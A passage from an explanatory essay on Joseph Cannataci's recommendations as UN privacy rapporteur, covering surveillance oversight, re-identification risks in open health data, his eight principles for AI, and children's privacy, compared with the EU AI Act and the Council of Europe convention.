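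He also addressed a fear that his "friends" in the Council had not stated openly, which was that repressive governments might take over the negotiations and produce a treaty that justified their own surveillance. In "Games people play" he had called this a genuine concern, and in the debate he said he sympathised with it but that it would not solve the problem. That is true, but a bad treaty could be worse than none. He had given a better answer in the chapter, where he suggested that a smaller group of democracies agree on rules first and admit other states once they sincerely accepted the same values.

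Germany did not change its position after the debate. Niels Annen, a minister of state at the foreign office, told parliament that the government saw no gap in international law and knew of no country that would join such a treaty. Talmon, a professor of international law in Bonn, thought that a widely ratified treaty would strengthen privacy but severely limit what intelligence services could collect. In his view, Germany had put national security first. He also recalled that a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had proposed an "Intelligence Codex" among European states in 2015, without success.

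The draft made no further progress at the UN, as Cannataci acknowledged in his last report.

### Country visits

While the treaty stalled, he tried to improve national systems one at a time. His six official visits were to the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Argentina and South Korea. He had also asked to visit China, India and South Africa. He went mainly to countries with strong democratic traditions, partly because he expected them to set an example and partly because a rapporteur can only visit countries that agree.

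In June 2017, he recommended that the US Congress treat mass surveillance as disproportionate and unnecessary in a democracy, and that foreigners get the same safeguards and remedies as Americans. France impressed him more. The law there required an oversight commission, the CNCTR, to review requests for domestic surveillance before they went ahead. Since March 2017, the CNCTR had reviewed requests for surveillance abroad in the same way, at the government's request but without any legal obligation. Cannataci wanted France to make this review a legal requirement, since a government can withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time.

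His opinion changed most on Britain. After he called its oversight a joke in 2015, the trade blog Commsrisk agreed with him but ridiculed the idea that one man from the UN could change British policy with such language. In 2017 he still complained that Britain had not shown him the evidence, some of it classified, that might justify bulk collection. For that reason he welcomed a December 2016 ruling by the European Union's highest court against the general and indiscriminate retention of communications data. He also quoted at length a critic of the ruling, David Anderson, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who thought the judges should have looked for actual harm instead of predicting how people would feel.

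By the time Cannataci visited Britain in June 2018, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister had signed them. It had also created a commissioner with inspectors to check how the agencies used their powers. In his closing statement he praised these reforms, reversing his verdict of 2015. He had originally complained that the oversight bodies lacked resources, and Britain had done much to fix that, though it had kept its bulk surveillance powers.

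### Overseeing the overseers' blind spot

Cannataci thought that most oversight bodies lacked money, technical knowledge or access to information. In 2016 he founded the International Intelligence Oversight Forum, an annual meeting where these bodies could compare methods in confidence. The first meeting, in Bucharest, drew more than 60 delegates from 20 countries, and the second, in Brussels, drew 80 from 30 countries. He called the forum an "unqualified success". The attendance shows that overseers wanted such a meeting, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the forum changed how any of them worked.

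When an intelligence service passes personal data to a foreign partner, its national overseer usually can't follow the data abroad, and the partner's overseer may not know where it came from. This problem affected nearly all of them, and national laws often didn't address it. In 2019 Cannataci proposed a rule that if services can exchange data, that data must be open to oversight. That year he also drafted a questionnaire for comparing states' surveillance systems and proposed changes to the Security Service Act in his own country, Malta.

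The rule on exchanges is probably his most practical proposal on surveillance. A government can adopt it without waiting for a treaty or disclosing any operation to the public, but it needs its foreign partners to let an outsider see material they supplied in secret.

### The draft returns as guidance

After he left the UN post, Cannataci took the draft to the Council of Europe, where he had started. Convention 108+, the Council's modernised data protection treaty, covers national security and defence, but Article 11 lets states make exceptions to many of its rules for those purposes. It also allows exceptions for public safety, criminal justice, important economic interests, the independence of the courts and "other essential objectives of general public interest".

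An exception must have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. States can go further for security and defence, for example by limiting the powers of the data protection authority or international scrutiny of whether their laws work. They must then provide independent and effective review and supervision.

Governments wanted to know what they would have to do to comply. The Council of Europe's *Working Draft Legal Instrument on Government-Led Surveillance and Oversight* (2022) proposed an answer, drawing heavily on the MAPPING text and Cannataci's UN consultations. It would protect everyone, whatever their nationality or residence, against digital surveillance by a state or its contractors. It would also cover metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and where) and data originally collected for another purpose,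 but not a police officer following a suspect on foot.

Under the draft, only a body established by a public law could carry out surveillance, and it would normally need advance permission from an independent authority whose members were as secure in their jobs as judges. The authority could consider only whether there was reasonable suspicion. The main exception is that the surveillance body could watch foreign soldiers, police and intelligence officers without a warrant.

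A second independent authority would check how the agencies had used the permission they were given. Britain would not meet this requirement, because the same commissioner's office approves warrants and inspects the agencies afterwards. A parliamentary committee would review the agencies at least every three months and could cut off a programme's funding. Where practical, the state would also pay for an advocate to defend the interests of a target who didn't know about the surveillance.

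Afterwards, the agency would have to explain the surveillance in writing to the people affected, unless an independent authority decided that this would harm an investigation. Those people could then seek redress. The draft would also forbid governments from forcing companies to weaken encryption or store data inside the country.

To get data held abroad, an agency would have to make a valid request under an agreed cross-border procedure. States could share intelligence only with countries that had equivalent safeguards, and their overseers would have to be able to examine both the sharing and the agreements behind it. This is very close to Cannataci's 2019 rule.

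The draft is less clear about bulk surveillance. Its definition of surveillance includes bulk collection, which suggests that the rules are meant to regulate it, but the commentary says that lawful surveillance involves "no bulk collection of information". The commentary cites European judgments from 2015 and 2016, but in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that bulk interception can be lawful if there are safeguards at every stage. A government that wants to keep its bulk powers would have good reason to object to the commentary on this point.

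The Council of Europe committee responsible for the convention had to decide whether to turn the draft into a recommendation or a model law. Neither would be binding, but countries had copied the 1987 police recommendation into their legislation and might do the same with this text. Convention 108+ was not yet in force when the committee received the draft in 2022.

In March 2026, Ana Brian Nougrères, his successor at the UN, gave the argument for new law some support when she raised the lack of rules on collecting personal data directly from abroad. Cannataci had illustrated a similar gap with the French Yahoo user. Her point makes the 2018 claim that existing law was sufficient harder to defend, though negotiating a treaty would be just as difficult.

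## What did he recommend on big data, artificial intelligence and children's data?

Cannataci's reports on data and artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the idea that privacy matters because it lets people develop their personalities freely. In "Games people play", his chapter in Vermeulen and Lievens's book, he traced this idea to two texts he came across during his doctorate. One was an anthropologist's paper on privacy among the Inuit, including families in one-room igloos. The other was a 1983 judgment on the census, in which Germany's Constitutional Court linked control over one's own data to the free development of personality.

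On this view, an organisation can harm people without revealing any secret. For example, software might predict that a teenager will struggle at school and offer her only easy courses. That would limit who she can become, even if nobody else sees the prediction.

In March 2017 the UN Human Rights Council recognised privacy as an "enabling right to the free development of personality". Cannataci had asked for a debate on this a year earlier and thought the resolution reflected his work. It may have, but the idea was already in the constitutions of Germany and Brazil, the two countries that had done most to create his post.

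### Privacy and culture

He discussed the idea at conferences in New York, Tunis and Hong Kong in 2016 and 2017, each with roughly 65 to 90 people. Some campaigners objected to discussing cultural differences because they feared it would undermine privacy as a universal right. He answered by comparing privacy to Coca-Cola, which is sold almost everywhere but tastes different in Mexico, where the bottler uses cane sugar, than in the United States, where it contains corn syrup. He argued that everyone has a right to privacy and its core values are the same everywhere, while climate, religion, wealth and technology affect the details. For example, a family with several rooms will expect a kind of privacy that a family with one room can't have.

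The comparison with Coca-Cola has an important flaw, because Coca-Cola has a recipe and a company that decides which changes to allow. Cannataci admitted that nobody had finished working out what the core of privacy contains or where the right ends. Until somebody does, it is hard to say whether a particular restriction is a harmless local variation or a violation.

### Why removing names is not enough

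"Big data" means very large collections of data that software searches for patterns. "Open data" is data that governments publish for anyone to use. David Watts, a former privacy commissioner for the Australian state of Victoria, led Cannataci's task force on both. Cannataci's *Right to privacy* (2017) and *Right to privacy* (2018) are the task force's interim and final reports.

The interim report argued that the purpose of open data had changed, according to a summary by OpenGov Asia (2017), a news site about government technology. Open data was supposed to help citizens see what their government was doing, but governments had begun to publish data about their citizens instead. They usually removed the names first and assumed that this made the records anonymous.

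In August 2016, Australia's health department tried to help medical researchers by putting online the records of a tenth of the people who had claimed public health benefits since 1984 or subsidised medicines since 2003. The file covered about 2.9 million people and listed their prescriptions, operations, tests and appointments, but not their test results. The department withdrew it after reports that outsiders could easily decrypt the doctors' identities, but people had already downloaded it 1,500 times. Researchers at the University of Melbourne later showed that they could identify patients too.

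Suppose you know when a politician's two children were born and that she had a knee operation last March. There may be only one record in the file that fits. Once you find it, you can read about every other treatment she has had, including any she has kept secret.

More detail makes a record more useful for research but also makes the person easier to recognise. The interim report therefore concluded that nobody could securely anonymise detailed individual records without making them much less useful. Totals and averages are easier to protect. One method, differential privacy, adds small random errors to published statistics so they reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data.

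Australia's privacy regulator accepted that patients could be identified, but found that they were not "reasonably identifiable" under the Privacy Act. As far as Cannataci knew, nobody had told the patients.

In 2017 he told governments not to release personal data unless the safeguards were "bulletproof", according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group. His draft would have allowed them to publish sensitive individual records if there was sound evidence that the anonymisation would hold. After a consultation in Australia in July 2018, he recommended instead that open data contain no individual records at all until someone finds a way to tell unambiguously whether a file contains personal information. He knew of no such way, so this was in effect a ban. Researchers could still use the records in secure facilities, and governments could publish a record if the person concerned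 agreed.

He also opposed making it a crime to re-identify people in the public interest. The Melbourne researchers had exposed a government mistake, and a law against such work would mainly protect officials who make such mistakes.

The ban is strict but reasonable, because a government can't recall a file once people have downloaded it. The evidence for the ban came largely from one country, though according to the interim report there were numerous other cases.

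The final report also supported the right of indigenous peoples to control data about their communities, lands and customs. On most other points Cannataci did not propose new rules. He thought it was too early to write special principles for big data because no one yet knew how well the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Convention 108+ would work. He advised states to ratify the convention and to copy the regulation's stronger safeguards where they could.

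### Health, gender and COVID-19

Cannataci presented a report on health data to the General Assembly in 2019. A task force started by Steve Steffensen of the Dell Medical School in Texas had prepared it, a year later than planned. Cannataci had also recommended that Britain set clear public guidelines for sharing National Health Service data and give the office of the National Data Guardian a legal basis.

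His work on gender began with an online consultation in 2018 and led to a report to the Human Rights Council in 2019 and further recommendations in 2020. He started from the observation that a breach of privacy doesn't affect everyone equally. A leaked address, for example, may endanger a woman who has fled a violent husband but only annoy her neighbour.

In 2020 he presented a report to the General Assembly on the pandemic's implications for privacy. He later praised South Korea for changing its COVID-19 measures after reconsidering their effect on privacy, according to UN Geneva's *COVID, State Surveillance, Smartphones, Mega Tech-corporations and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a July 2021 Council debate.

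### Eight principles for AI

In his 2018 report, Cannataci had called for independent experts to oversee AI and described the need for a legal framework as "urgent and critical". The framework he then proposed came from a task force on companies' use of personal data. He had started the task force earlier than planned because of events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The group held five meetings, the first in Malta in September 2018, and large technology companies and campaign groups took part. It drafted recommendations on AI, and an international consultation on the draft drew 28 responses. The resulting text became the first half of his final report in 2021.

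The report covers every "AI solution", meaning an AI system used to guide, predict or make decisions that affect people. It exempts only private use at home. Each system needs a "manager", a designer, developer or operator who is responsible for it. In 1989 Cannataci had asked whom the victim of a faulty expert system could sue. Under this rule, the victim would at least know who was responsible for the system.

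The table applies the eight principles to an invented example, a welfare office that uses a model to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks.

| Principle | Main requirement | What the welfare office would do (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Without an international framework, a system used in several countries should consist of separate national systems | Run the model under one country's law, even if the supplier is foreign |
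| Ethical and lawful basis | The manager needs a legal ground, such as a law or informed consent, and must assess every new use afresh | Rely on a law that permits the screening, and not reuse the model for immigration checks without a new assessment |
| Data fundamentals | Data must be accurate, current, non-discriminatory and limited to what the purpose requires | Update old income records and leave out data it doesn't need |
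| Responsibility and oversight | One person or organisation takes full responsibility, and an independent regulator supervises | Publish who answers for wrong results |
| Control | The manager checks for bias before launch and regularly afterwards, and can stop the system at any time | Compare error rates between groups and suspend the model if it treats one unfairly |
| Transparency and "explainability" | The public can find out the system's purpose, its data sources and whether a human makes the final decision | Tell claimants that software screens their claims, and what data it uses |
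| Rights of the data subject | People can see and correct their data, object, complain, and request a human decision | Have an official review a claim if the claimant has good reason to doubt the result |
| Safeguards | The manager assesses the risks to human rights and data protection before any use, even a trial | Complete the assessment before the pilot, then encrypt the files and restrict access |

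Most of this is ordinary data protection law applied to AI, but the report adds some practical advice on testing. For example, before launch, a manager could put a sealed copy of the system online so that outsiders could enter data and see the output.

Under the rules, people must be able to withdraw consent at any time without negative consequences. A benefit claimant who needs the money can't really refuse consent, so the welfare office would do better to rely on a law instead.

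The publicity rule is weaker because the manager must publish the necessary information "at a minimum" in a privacy policy, and Cannataci's own CONSENT project had found that few people regularly read such policies.

### Problems with the principles

The report sets a requirement that, by its own account, often cannot be met. Under the control principle, it must be clear which factors a system considers and how it weighs them against each other. (The transparency principle says only that the published information "may include" the weighting.) But the report explains that a deep neural network passes data through many hidden layers, which conceal the criteria for its decisions. Publishing the algorithm would not help much, because an engineer can read every number inside the network and still be unable to say why it flagged a particular claim.

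Cannataci's fallback was to compare a system's results continuously with its intended purpose, and to correct or stop it if they diverge. This is sensible, and a manager can do it without understanding the network. The manager could discover that a model flags too many single mothers, but not explain to one of them why it flagged her. Cannataci should have stated in the report which requirement prevails. He could, for instance, have limited decisions about benefits to simple scoring formulas whose weights anyone can read.

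The jurisdiction principle would clearly help the person affected, who would know which country's courts to go to. But it would be expensive, especially for small countries, and it leaves unclear how to treat a model trained on data from all over the world. It also fits poorly with the 2022 Council of Europe version of Cannataci's surveillance draft, which would forbid governments from forcing companies to store data inside the country. He did regard the split as a temporary measure until an international mechanism existed for settling such questions.

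The report says that human judgement must always dominate the monitoring of AI, because machines monitored only by other machines create more unforeseen risks. In areas such as medicine and the courts, AI should support decisions but not make the final ones. In other areas, the report accepts fully automated decisions, and people can demand a human decision only if they have "reasonable doubts" about the result. People who can't find out how the model reached its result will struggle to show that their doubts are reasonable. The report also doesn't address officials who approve whatever the computer suggests.

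The report is about data and discrimination, and does not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI. It requires managers to be able to stop a system at any time and assumes that they can. The 2018 report did warn that AI could change "our chances of survival", citing a book by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, but the dangers it then listed were profiling, targeted messages, the identification of anonymous people and automated decisions.

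### Children's privacy

The second half of the 2021 report, which drew on nearly 60 submissions, argues that adults often restrict children's privacy in the name of protecting them. Parents monitor children more as the children get older, although teenagers need more independence. Children aged five to seven generally don't regard monitoring as an invasion of privacy, but those aged 15 to 17 often object to it. Cannataci wanted parental controls to take account of a child's maturity and opinions.

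He was also worried about companies and schools. The report cites an analysis of 496 educational apps in 22 countries. Of the 123 apps tested by hand, 79 shared user data with third parties such as advertisers. Pupils can't easily refuse, because school is compulsory. During the pandemic, some governments waived their privacy rules for online lessons.

He recommended that states:

- prohibit automated profiling of children, except in exceptional circumstances and with legal safeguards;
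- collect children's biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, only as an exceptional measure;
- let children use encryption and remain anonymous or use pseudonyms online;
- adopt age-based standards only with great caution, when there is no better means.

The last recommendation is the most debatable. Cannataci is right that two 13-year-olds can differ greatly in what they understand, and he cites a bill in Ontario that would let young people request their records based on capacity instead of age. But a website can't easily judge a child's maturity, and trying to might require more personal data than a date of birth. He acknowledges in the report that the idea needs more work.

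Another conflict concerns encryption. The report also recommends that the law let companies search voluntarily for images of child sexual abuse, if they do so lawfully and proportionately. A company can't read messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt, so it would have to scan them on the user's device or use weaker encryption. The report doesn't specify which would be acceptable.

### Reception

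The report appeared in January 2021, but the Human Rights Council didn't discuss it until July. The Council had cancelled the debate planned for 5 March because Cannataci had submitted three of his six reports on country visits too late for the governments concerned to comment. Its leadership expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with him. He replied that the code of conduct set no deadlines and that he had waited for better evidence, according to UN Geneva. Because of the delay, states had not yet debated his AI principles when the European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act in April.

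In July some states warned that biased data could deepen discrimination and that AI surveillance posed unprecedented risks. Speakers welcomed the attention to children. The International Commission of Jurists supported the AI recommendations and agreed that no system could fully replace human judgement in court. But it wanted more detail on the right to an effective remedy and a proper debate about the recommendations' format and content.

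OII Europe's *UN Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy acknowledges violation of intersex* (2021) welcomed the half of Cannataci's report about children. The group represents intersex people, who are born with sex characteristics that don't fit typical definitions of male or female. It had sent him evidence that clearly influenced the text. The report listed unnecessary medical treatment and the publication of details about children's genitals among the violations.

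### Comparison with later AI rules

In September 2021 the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) published its own report on AI, *The right to privacy in the digital age*. It cites Cannataci's first report, from 2016, but not his AI principles, which set conditions for using AI. OHCHR went further than he did and wanted states to ban some uses outright, such as governments' "social scoring" of individuals. It also called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces until the authorities could show that it met privacy standards and did not discriminate.

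OHCHR also described a real system much like the invented one above. Dutch authorities combined data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance to detect welfare fraud, and used the system in poor and minority neighbourhoods. A court banned it for infringing the right to privacy. Cannataci's principles would have required the authorities to carry out a new assessment before reusing the data and to check the system for bias before launching it, but would not necessarily have led to a ban.

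The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains many similar duties. It classes AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using these systems, and people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation. Unlike Cannataci's principles, the Act applies its heaviest duties only to high-risk systems, and it bans a few practices, including social scoring. It doesn't require companies to split their systems by country.

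Many of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is closer in form to his principles. It sets general duties on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, remedies and risk assessment, and leaves the details to national law. But states can choose how to apply it to private companies, whereas Cannataci wanted the same principles for the public and private sectors. States also don't have to apply it to national security.

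These similarities are not evidence that he influenced either text. His 2021 report refers readers to the Council of Europe committee that was already working on AI rules, and both he and the legislators drew on existing European data protection law.
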